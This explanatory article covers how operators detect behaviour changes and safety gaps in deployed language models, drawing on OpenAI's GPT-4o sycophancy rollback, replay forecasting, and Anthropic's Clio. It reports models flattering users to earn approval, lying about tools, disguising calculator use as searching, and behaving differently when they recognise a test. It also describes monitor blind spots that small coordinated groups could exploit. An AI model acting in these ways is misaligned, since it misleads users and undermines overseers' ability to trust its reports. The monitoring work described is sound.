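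Checks on single requests can easily miss such a change, because many sycophantic responses break no rule by themselves. The operator has to compare how two versions respond to similar inputs. OpenAI made several such comparisons before the release, and later published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29 according to VentureBeat (2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on May 2, describes the tests.

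### Why the April 2025 tests failed

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

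| Check before release | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Ratings, preferences and usage don't separate good advice from flattery |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off | They worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

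OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block releases, so a sycophancy test might not have blocked this update either. The update's metrics were good, but the testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

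The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the new version and were also among the trial's measures of success. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well on those ratings whether or not its advice has improved.

OpenAI also describes using AI judges to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood is getting worse and consider whether ChatGPT's behaviour was the cause. This can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. But flattery tends to please people, so the method would probably have missed much of what went wrong in April.

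After the full release on April 25, OpenAI monitored early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the old version, which took about 24 hours. Neither account gives a rate of sycophantic responses before or after the update, so the size of the change is unknown.

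OpenAI then decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates. Adler told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for this rule, and an operator can look for similar gaps by listing every rule in its policy next to the test that covers it.

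### Three measurements of the October 2025 update

By October 2025, GPT-5 had become ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had updated it to respond better in mental-health conversations. OpenAI measured the improvement with automated tests, clinicians' ratings and live traffic.

| Subject | Automated tests: compliant responses, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 | Clinicians: fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o | Production: fewer non-compliant responses than before |
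|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% and 92% | 39% (677 cases) | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% and 91% | 52% (630 cases) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% and 97% | 42% (507 cases) | about 80% |

The automated results look more like the others when expressed as reductions in failures. For psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8% of responses, a reduction of 89%. The reductions for the other two subjects are 61% and 94%. The three figures for psychosis and mania (89%, 65% and 39%) measure different things, so the differences between them don't show that any of them is wrong.

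The production figure is a 65% reduction from the GPT-5 version of August 15, while the clinicians' figure is a 39% reduction from GPT-4o. If both figures applied to the same conversations and the update gave 35 bad responses, the August version would have given 100 and GPT-4o about 57. The August GPT-5 would then have been much worse than the older GPT-4o. That is possible, but differences in the conversations and the criteria could also explain the gap.

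For the automated tests, OpenAI chose more than 1,000 conversations per subject that were likely to produce bad responses, as it did for its tests of long conversations. A model can improve a lot on such conversations and only a little on others. The comparison would also favour the new version if OpenAI picked many of the conversations because the previous GPT-5 had failed on them.

Disagreements between clinicians probably make the measured reductions in undesired responses too small. If each clinician labels about 85% of responses correctly, as their rate of agreement suggests, and the true share of undesired responses fell from 40% to 8%, the share they labelled as undesired would fall from 43% to 21%. They would measure a 52% reduction when the true reduction was 80%.

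Production traffic is the most realistic of the three measurements, but OpenAI published only relative changes. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. For self-harm, the reduction combines the effects of the model update and additional safeguards. All three measurements improved for all three subjects, which is good evidence that the update helped, but not of how much.

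### Drift between two versions

Many of these difficulties disappear when an operator gives both versions the same prompts. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed systems, define a drift statistic for this purpose:

**D = P[g(old, x) ≠ g(new, x)]**

Here x is a request, and g is the outcome a version produces for it, such as answering, refusing or referring the case to a person. D is the probability that the two versions produce different outcomes. Operators can estimate D on a regression set, a stored collection of prompts that they rerun after every update.

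Suppose each version refuses 100 of 10,000 prompts.

| | New version refuses | New version answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Old version answers | 60 | 9,840 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Both versions refuse 1% of the 10,000 prompts, but they disagree on 120 of them, so drift is 1.2%. If the 60 newly answered prompts ask for weapon instructions and the 60 newly refused ones are chemistry homework, the update has made the model less safe and less useful. If it is the other way round, the update has improved both. A reviewer can tell which has happened by reading the 120 prompts instead of all 10,000. Abbas and colleagues similarly use drift to find requests that need inspection, and don't count it as a failure in itself.

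The drift statistic misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. GPT-4o's sycophancy is an example. If the old version questions a reckless plan and the new one praises it, both responses count as answers, so the measured drift is zero. To catch this, an operator has to define the outcomes more finely, for instance as "challenges the plan" and "endorses the plan".

Some drift is also just randomness. Suppose 200 borderline prompts each have a 50% chance of a refusal. A single, unchanged version would refuse about 100 of them on each run, and two runs would disagree on about 100, which is a drift of 1% across the 10,000 prompts. To remove this noise, the operator can run each version twice and compute

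**excess drift = D − (D_old + D_new) / 2**

D_old is the drift between two runs of the old version, and D_new is the drift between two runs of the new one. If every response is counted as either an answer or a refusal, and the runs are independent, the excess equals the average squared change in the probability of a refusal. If two runs of each version in the example differed on 1% of prompts, the excess would be only 0.2%. That could mean that 20 prompts went from always being answered to always being refused, or the reverse, or that the probability of a refusal changed by 50 percentage points on 80 prompts.

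### Paired tests

Drift measures how many decisions changed, but an operator may also want to know whether the overall refusal rate has really moved. The usual test for this is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the versions disagree. If the old version alone refuses b prompts and the new version alone refuses c, the test computes

**χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)**

A result above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely. In the example, b and c are both 60, so the result is 0. This correctly indicates no change in the rate, which is why the test can't replace the drift statistic.

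Suppose both versions refuse 80 of the 10,000 prompts, the old one alone refuses another 10, and the new one alone refuses another 30. The refusal rate has risen from 0.9% to 1.1%. The test gives 400 / 40 = 10, and chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 0.2% of the time. If the operator had instead given each version its own random set of 10,000 prompts and counted 90 and 110 refusals, the difference would have been well within normal variation. An unpaired comparison would need about five times as many prompts for equally strong evidence, because one set might happen to contain more prompts that the models tend to refuse.

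An operator that tests 20 kinds of behaviour at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm per update even if nothing has changed. To reduce false alarms, it can require stronger evidence from each test or confirm a result on new prompts. Stored prompts become outdated, so Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a fresh set as well.

### Changes in the mix of users

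Live traffic normally doesn't allow paired tests, because each request goes to only one version. Comparing the weeks before and after an update mixes changes in the model with changes in what people ask.

Suppose 1% of requests come from people in distress, and the model gives an unsafe response to 2% of those and to 0.01% of all others. The overall rate is about 0.03%. If the share of requests from people in distress doubles, the overall rate rises to about 0.05%, although the model behaves exactly as before. To correct for this, the operator calculates the rate for each group and then combines the rates using the group sizes from a fixed reference period:

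**standardised rate = Σ (reference share of group × current rate in group)**

In the example, the standardised rate stays at 0.03%. The correction works only for groups the operator can identify, and it doesn't help if requests within a group become harder.

Measures of overall change in traffic can miss a shift in a small, dangerous part of it. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, therefore tracks attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, predicted toxicity and missed toxic comments alongside general changes in wording. The system updates its classifier when any of seven measures crosses its threshold. If each measure had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would give a false alarm about 30% of the time, so operators using such a rule have to set each threshold strictly.

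Changes in the mix of requests and other day-to-day changes can affect the rate of misbehaviour more than a new version does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one version than between one version and the next. OpenAI also changed system prompts during these periods, so changes in users' requests weren't the only cause. The production figures for the October 2025 update may also partly reflect changes like these rather than the update itself.

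### Canary releases

A canary release avoids most of this problem by giving the new version to a small random group of users while everyone else keeps the old one. Both groups use the service at the same time, so a news event or a school holiday affects them equally. The operator should assign each user to one version rather than assigning each request separately, because switching models in the middle of a conversation would hide failures that develop over a session.

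A canary release can miss changes in harmful behaviour because it sends few requests to the new version. If 1% of a service's 10 million daily requests go to the new version, and 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, the new version will produce about 10 harmful responses a day. An alarm set at 16 or more a day would go off falsely on about 5% of days. It would catch a doubling of the rate in one day about 84% of the time, but a 20% increase only about 16% of the time. For a harm that occurs once in a million responses, even a doubled rate would produce no cases on 82% of days. These figures assume that the operator finds every harmful response and that the responses are independent, so a real canary release would do worse.

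OpenAI's April 2025 user trial had a similar design and failed because of what it measured. A small, short trial can also miss effects that take weeks to develop. In its first account, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Cumulative-sum alarms for slow change

Some changes are too gradual for any single comparison to detect. An alarm similar to Pinterest's that requires a 6% change from one week to the next would never detect a steady increase of 1% a week, even though the rate would be 68% higher after a year.

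A cumulative-sum alarm, a method from factory quality control, adds up small deviations from a fixed normal level:

**S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − μ − k)**

Here x is today's count, μ is the normal count, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't offset a later increase. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, h. Operators commonly set k at half the increase they want to detect and h at four or five times the standard deviation of the daily count.

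Suppose an operator normally confirms 100 harmful responses a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and sets k at 5 and h at 50. If the count begins to rise by one a day, and random variation is ignored, S stays at zero for five days and then grows by 1, 2, 3 and so on. It passes h on day 15, when S is 55 and the daily count is 115. A simple alarm set at 130 a day would not go off until day 30.

With random variation included, a sudden and lasting increase from 100 to 110 triggers the cumulative-sum alarm after about 10 days on average, compared with about 44 days for the simple alarm. The cumulative-sum alarm also has fewer false alarms, roughly one every two and a half years compared with one every two years. The calculation assumes that the days are independent, so an operator should first remove regular patterns such as quieter weekends.

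The operator also has to decide when to reset the rate of harmful responses it treats as normal. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year. If each update raised the rate by 5%, and the operator reset the normal level each time, the rate would end up 28% higher without triggering an alarm. Comparing the rate with a fixed level as well as a recent one prevents this. A rise could also come from a shift in the classifier's scores or a change in the labelling model, and the alarm doesn't identify the cause.

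### Faults under an unchanged model name

Behaviour can also change when the operator hasn't released a new version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and September 2025. It doesn't report any safety failures, but similar faults could affect safety metrics.

- **Misrouted requests.** From August 5, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on August 29 made this worse, and in the worst hour the fault affected 16% of requests.
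- **Corrupted output.** From August 25, a configuration error on one type of chip sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the response.
- **A compiler fault.** A code change, also deployed in late August, exposed a hidden fault in the software that translates Anthropic's code for those chips. The model sometimes lost the most probable next token from its options. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault, and Anthropic removed it because it thought it had solved the underlying problem.

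Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary groups. It says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so user reports seemed contradictory. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

The first fault was also too rare for an ordinary test to detect. If an operator had sent 1,000 test prompts through the affected service in early August, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. If half of those produced a wrong answer, the score would have dropped by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error of about one point in either direction on a test where the model usually scores 90%. In the worst hour, the score would have dropped by about eight points, which is easy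 to see, but only if the operator had run the test through the live servers during that hour.

Counting users rather than requests also made the problem look larger. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted, far higher than the share of requests that were misrouted. After one message was misrouted, a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

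Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems and had developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It runs Claude on three hardware platforms and wants the same quality from each, so it could also send the same prompts to all three, compute the drift statistic, and investigate any excess drift. An operator's logs should also record the hardware platform, server group and system prompt with each request, because faulty and normal responses would carry the same model name.

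### Replaying production conversations

OpenAI has developed a way to test a model on realistic traffic before release. It takes real conversations with the current version, removes the last response, and has the unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader then counts bad responses of each kind to forecast how common they will be after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same grader on live traffic to check the forecast.

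Williams and colleagues tested whether simulating deployment could predict a model's behaviour before release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might have been 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

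Replay was especially good at predicting the direction of large changes. For disallowed content, 13 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive versions, and replay predicted the direction of 12. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused bad responses before, predicted only seven. Three of its six misses were for extremist content, where the difficult prompts produced no failures from any version. Another was for help with violent crime, where failures on the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 while the production rate fell by almost half. The automated figures for October 2025 also come from difficult conversations, which is another reason not to read them as forecasts for live traffic.

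The forecasts of actual rates were less reliable. The following rates for GPT-5.4 are per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
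| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often. It missed a rise of about 150% in responses that encourage emotional reliance, one of the three subjects of the October 2025 update. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something.

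A much simpler forecast is that the new version will behave like the old one. Replay beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but replay's average score was slightly worse. Replay also beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Before a release, though, an operator doesn't know which categories will change that much.

The forecasts in the table also came too late to guide the release of GPT-5.4. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the method and registered new ones on April 20. The researchers hadn't looked at the results by then, so the new forecasts were a fair test of the method. Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release, and they also beat the simple forecast in just 11 categories.

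To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the actual rates, so any gap had to come from the simulation itself. This gap was the main cause of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the replays generated responses slightly differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed this.

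Replay has a big advantage over traditional tests because models find it hard to recognise as a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 99–100% of traditional tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore be more likely to misbehave in a replay than in a traditional test.

The method can't measure harms that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. It also replaces only one response, so it can't show escalation over a session. It would not automatically have prevented the GPT-4o release either. None of the 20 categories covers sycophancy in general, although two cover emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions. OpenAI also searches the replayed responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and this search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1,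 the model in which it first appeared. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that the estimated rates were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average. Such estimates are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but usually too crude to detect a change between two versions. The errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of the work that people now give to agents. For its own coding agents, OpenAI has a second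 model simulate the tools, with access to the original files and past tool responses. With this setup, another model did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones.

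## Finding what automated checks miss with Anthropic's Clio

Automated checks count only the harms they are designed to detect. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, each of the company's live classifiers targets a specific type of violation. If people find a harmful use that no classifier covers, the flag rate stays the same however common that use becomes. The operator discovers this gap only by examining unflagged traffic.

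Anthropic built Clio partly to find what automated checks miss. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system in which Claude summarises conversations and sorts them into groups, so that analysts can see what people use the model for without reading individual chats. Other developers had already clustered and summarised text in similar ways, but Clio applied the method to the live traffic of a major AI assistant. Most of the work described below builds on Clio.

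### From conversations to groups

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Each answer is at most two sentences long and leaves out names and other identifying details. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.

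An algorithm called k-means then divides the embeddings into k groups. It picks k starting points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. To name each group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, which helps it choose a name that distinguishes the group. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

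For safety work, Claude also rates each conversation from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needs immediate review, for example because of an explicit threat of violence). A group's concern score is the average rating of its conversations.

Before analysts see the results, Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

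Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy rules when it uses the tool to enforce its policies. Safety runs keep small groups of conversations and skip the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace a group back to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's policies, but by examining the group, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts and banned it.

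### Comparing concern scores with flag rates

To look for errors in its classifiers, Anthropic ran Clio on 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from October 31 to November 13, 2024. For each group, Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's concern score with the classifiers' flag rate. The two had a correlation of 0.71, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The groups where they disagree are worth investigating for classifier errors.

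| | Low flag rate | High flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| **High concern score** | Possible misses, such as some requests for explicit content | Agreement, such as "ethically unconstrained" roleplay |
| **Low concern score** | Agreement, such as legal discussions | Possible false positives, such as choosing a profile picture |

The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's policy prohibits. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of those in a group about unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes.

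These two percentages are flag rates, and the miss rates could be quite different. If every conversation in the roleplay group broke the policy, the classifiers missed 69% of them. If only the flagged 31% did, they missed none. Reviewers can narrow this down by estimating the share of the group that is harmful. With F for the group's flag rate and θ for that share,

**recall ≤ F / θ**

because the classifiers can't have caught more harmful conversations than they flagged. If reviewers found that 80% of each group broke the policy, recall would be at most 75% for the novels and 39% for the roleplay. A miss by the classifiers also doesn't mean that the user got harmful content, since Claude may have refused.

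To find false positives, Tamkin and colleagues grouped the flagged conversations and looked for groups with low concern scores. Job seekers who wanted help with their CVs often triggered flags, perhaps because CVs contain the kind of personal information that appears in attempts to track someone. Programming questions about security or networking often triggered them too, as did the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that accompanied the paper, adds questions about web scraping. A flag rate for all traffic would hide these errors, as it hid the refusals of graduate-level chemistry questions.

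The comparison assumes the concern score is correct, but a model produces that score too. Claude's ratings and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 on 200 conversations, half of them already flagged. That is good enough to decide which groups to examine first, but when the automated check and the concern score disagree, reviewers still have to decide which is wrong.

The method also can't reveal a kind of harm that both the classifiers and the concern score miss. Its group ends up in the same corner of the table as the legal discussions. This is a real risk at Anthropic because the live classifiers are also Claude models.

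### Later uses of the method

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Anthropic used Clio to study the kinds of work people bring to Claude. Classifying groups of conversations gave similar results to classifying each conversation individually for many questions, including how usage divides among occupations. This supports using groups to study broad patterns, but it is little evidence about whether they reveal rare harms.

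Anthropic later added hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises interactions and then summarises the summaries. This can reveal harms that exist only in aggregate, such as click farms, which generate fake traffic. The model gets a list of potential harms and is also instructed to flag overtly harmful use that isn't on the list. The results determine which cases human reviewers read.

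In August 2026, Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and reported on a pilot that let outside researchers design their own studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes work with research teams at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 but saw only descriptions and counts for groups of conversations. Some of these descriptions were of prohibited activity, and Anthropic passes such findings to its Safeguards team. The pilot therefore also served as a search for coverage gaps, although no study was designed for that purpose.

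The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, and a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories. Such errors are hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. They first tested the questions on WildChat, where they could read every conversation, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

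### Four metrics for coverage gaps

Clio produces leads, but an operator also needs numbers to track over time to manage the gaps it uncovers. The most basic is the **miss rate**, the share of harmful requests that the checks fail to flag. It equals 1 minus recall, and the operator should calculate it separately by topic, language and product. In this invented example, an acceptable overall miss rate hides a serious gap in the checks on translation.

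| Type of request | Harmful requests | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for explicit content | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Translations of explicit content | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% |

Small groups need more labels than they would get in proportion to their traffic. If reviewers had found only ten harmful translations, and the automated checks had missed six of them, the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 31% to 83%. The operator should also fix the topics in advance, because two Clio runs on the same data produce different groups, and a group's miss rate could change only because its boundaries moved.

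The **share of confirmed incidents with no prior flag** measures how often the checks gave no warning. In testing before release, for example, none of the automated tests warned of sycophancy in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The metric depends on how the operator finds incidents, and an operator that investigates only flags will get a share of zero.

Suppose an operator confirms 40 incidents in a year, 30 by following up flags and 10 through reports from users, journalists or the police. If 6 of those 10 had no prior flag, the checks missed 15% of all confirmed incidents but 60% of those found independently of the flags. The 60% is the better guide to what the checks miss, though ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and incidents that reach the press aren't typical.

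The **time from discovery to a working check** runs from the day reviewers confirm a gap to the day a new check performs well enough on examples that weren't used to build it. The operator should set that standard in advance, for instance 80% recall at an acceptable false positive rate. If the operator stops counting when the check is installed, a check that doesn't work will count as a success. At 60 missed translations a day, a gap that stays open for three weeks lets through 1,260 harmful requests.

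A measure of how long gaps take to close also has to count gaps that are still open. If four gaps took 5, 8, 10 and 12 days to close and a fifth has been open for 90 days, an operator that published only the average for closed gaps, about nine days, would leave out the longest delay.

**Recurrence after the fix** is the miss rate for the same kind of harm once the new check is running. The number of misses can fall even if the check catches no larger share of the harm. If missed translations fall from 60 to 15 a day while harmful translations fall from 100 to 25, the check still misses 60% of them. Users may also adapt, so the operator should test close variants, such as a summary of an explicit text in another language. The operator should also measure false positives, because a crude fix could flag every literary translator working on a novel with a sex scene.

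### When reviewers find nothing

All four metrics depend on harms that someone has found. Two standard calculations estimate the harms that remain undetected. The simpler one applies when reviewers read a random sample and find no harm.

If a share p of requests is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n requests contains none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

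**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

For 3,000 requests, the bound is about 0.1%. If the true share were any higher, reviewers would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a harmful request. (The upper limit of a 95% Wilson interval would be slightly higher, at 0.13%, because that interval allows for error in both directions.)

A bound of 0.1% still allows many failures on a large service. In the example of the service with 10 million requests a day, the check catches 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and misses 100. If reviewers read 3,000 of the unflagged requests, they will find no misses about 97% of the time. That result would still allow for almost 10,000 misses a day, so recall could be as low as 8% when it is really 90%.

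To show that recall is at least 80%, the operator would have to review about 133,000 unflagged requests without finding any misses. The attempt would probably fail, because a sample of this size would contain at least one of the 100 real misses about 74% of the time. Sampling risky requests more heavily, as Pinterest does with posts, reduces the number of reviews only for harms that the risk score at least partly captures.

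The bound is weaker still for parts of the traffic. If the 3,000 requests are spread evenly over 30 languages, reviewers have read only 100 in each, and the bound for any one language is about 3%. The bound also weakens if the requests come from 300 sessions and a failure tends to affect a whole session. The sample is then equivalent to little more than 300 independent requests, so the bound is about 1%.

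Reviewers' mistakes raise the bound too. If they recognise only 80% of the harmful requests they read, finding none in 3,000 gives a bound of 0.125%. If they don't understand a kind of harm at all, no sample, however large, gives a bound on it.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

The other calculation, capture–recapture, comes from wildlife research. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. An operator can do the same with two detectors, such as a classifier and a team that follows up user reports.

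Suppose the first detector finds 80 harmful cases, the second finds 60, and 40 cases are on both lists. The second detector found 40 of the first one's 80 cases, or half. If it also finds half of all harmful cases, its 60 cases are half of the total, which must be 120. In general,

**estimated total = (first count × second count) / shared cases**

| | Second detector found it | Second detector missed it | Total |
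|---|---|---|---|
| First detector found it | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| First detector missed it | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 120 |

Together the detectors found 100 different cases, which leaves about 20 that neither found. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 105 to 134 total cases, or about 5 to 34 that neither detector found.

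The estimate assumes that the second detector is no more likely to find a case if the first detector found it. This assumption fails when both detectors miss the same kinds of cases. For example, there might really be 200 harmful cases, 80 of which are translations that neither detector recognises. If the detectors work independently on the other 120, they still find 80 and 60, with 40 in common. The formula again gives 120, but the detectors have missed 100 cases rather than the 20 implied by the estimate.

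The estimate is too low because the detectors have too many cases in common. Two independent detectors that found 80 and 60 of 200 cases would share about 24, and dividing 80 × 60 by 24 would give the correct total. These detectors share 40 because both find only the cases that are easy to recognise, so it looks as if they have found nearly everything. A smaller error occurs when both detectors find blatant cases more easily than subtle ones.

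The formula overestimates the total when the detectors specialise in different kinds of cases. If one works mainly on English and the other mainly on other languages, they might have only 10 cases in common, and the formula would give a total of 480. Unconfirmed cases can also inflate the estimate. If 10 of the 20 cases that only the second detector found turn out to be harmless, the total falls from 120 to 100, so reviewers should confirm every case before the total is calculated.

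Clio and Anthropic's classifiers would be a poor pair for this method. Both rely on Claude models, so they probably miss some of the same cases, which would make the estimate of unseen cases too low. User reports or random human review would make a better second detector because they fail for different reasons. An operator could also compare several pairs. If pairing the classifiers with user reports gives a much higher estimate than pairing them with Clio, a likely explanation is that Clio and the classifiers miss many of the same cases.

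### Rare harms and wrong summaries

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A group's concern score is the average of its conversations' ratings, so one conversation rated 5 and 99 rated 1 give a score of only 1.04. The published chart leaves out groups with a score below 1.75. For a group of 100 to reach that level, at least 19 conversations would need a rating of 5 if the rest were rated 1. An operator should therefore also look at the highest individual ratings.

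Coordinated offenders could try to keep their activity too small to form its own group. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many groups it uses because attackers could use that number to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

People checked 200 of Clio's summaries and found that 96% were accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some requests out. Clio also assigns each conversation to only one group, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. A conversation in which a user gets help with an essay and then asks for something harmful could end up in a group about homework, although Claude tends to focus on the more harmful request when it summarises.

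Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of the ordinary conversations to the right topic but only 84% of the concerning ones. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the test data, because Claude was evasive when it wrote the harmful examples and some of the harmful topics overlapped.

Clio's instructions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps analysts find problems, but the group names tend to make ordinary conversations look worse than they are. In the appendix, Anthropic gives the example of legal guidance that becomes "uncredentialed legal advice". If analysts ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong, so they should allow "nothing notable" as an answer.

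For these reasons, Anthropic advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. It recommends counting with a classifier that has fixed categories and using the groups to learn what each category contains. The published accuracy figures cover only conversation topics. They don't measure how well Claude judges its own behaviour or a user's emotional state, both of which matter for problems such as sycophancy and emotional reliance.

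### What privacy rules keep out of view

Privacy rules limit which gaps an operator can find. Anthropic excludes organisations with zero-retention agreements from all Clio runs, including safety runs, and the safety runs cover only some API traffic. The 2026 pilot left out all Team, Enterprise and API customers. A miss rate measured on Claude.ai may not apply to a product that another company has built on Claude, because its users, instructions and tasks can be quite different.

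Larger minimum group sizes protect users better but hide more small groups, and new kinds of misuse usually start small. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially for future research, after privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one group to a popular open-source tool. To keep small groups visible in its safety runs, Anthropic drops the minimums and restricts access instead, so users have to trust the employees who have that access.

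The Imperial testers could not identify any user in two weeks. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that this audit was too narrow. They extracted medical details from up to 65% of artificial patient chats in a local copy of Clio. *Urania* (2025) proposes a version with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published results. This version builds its descriptions from keywords that several conversations share. Its privacy guarantee is stronger, but it can't be used to find a single dangerous conversation because it hides the influence of each one.

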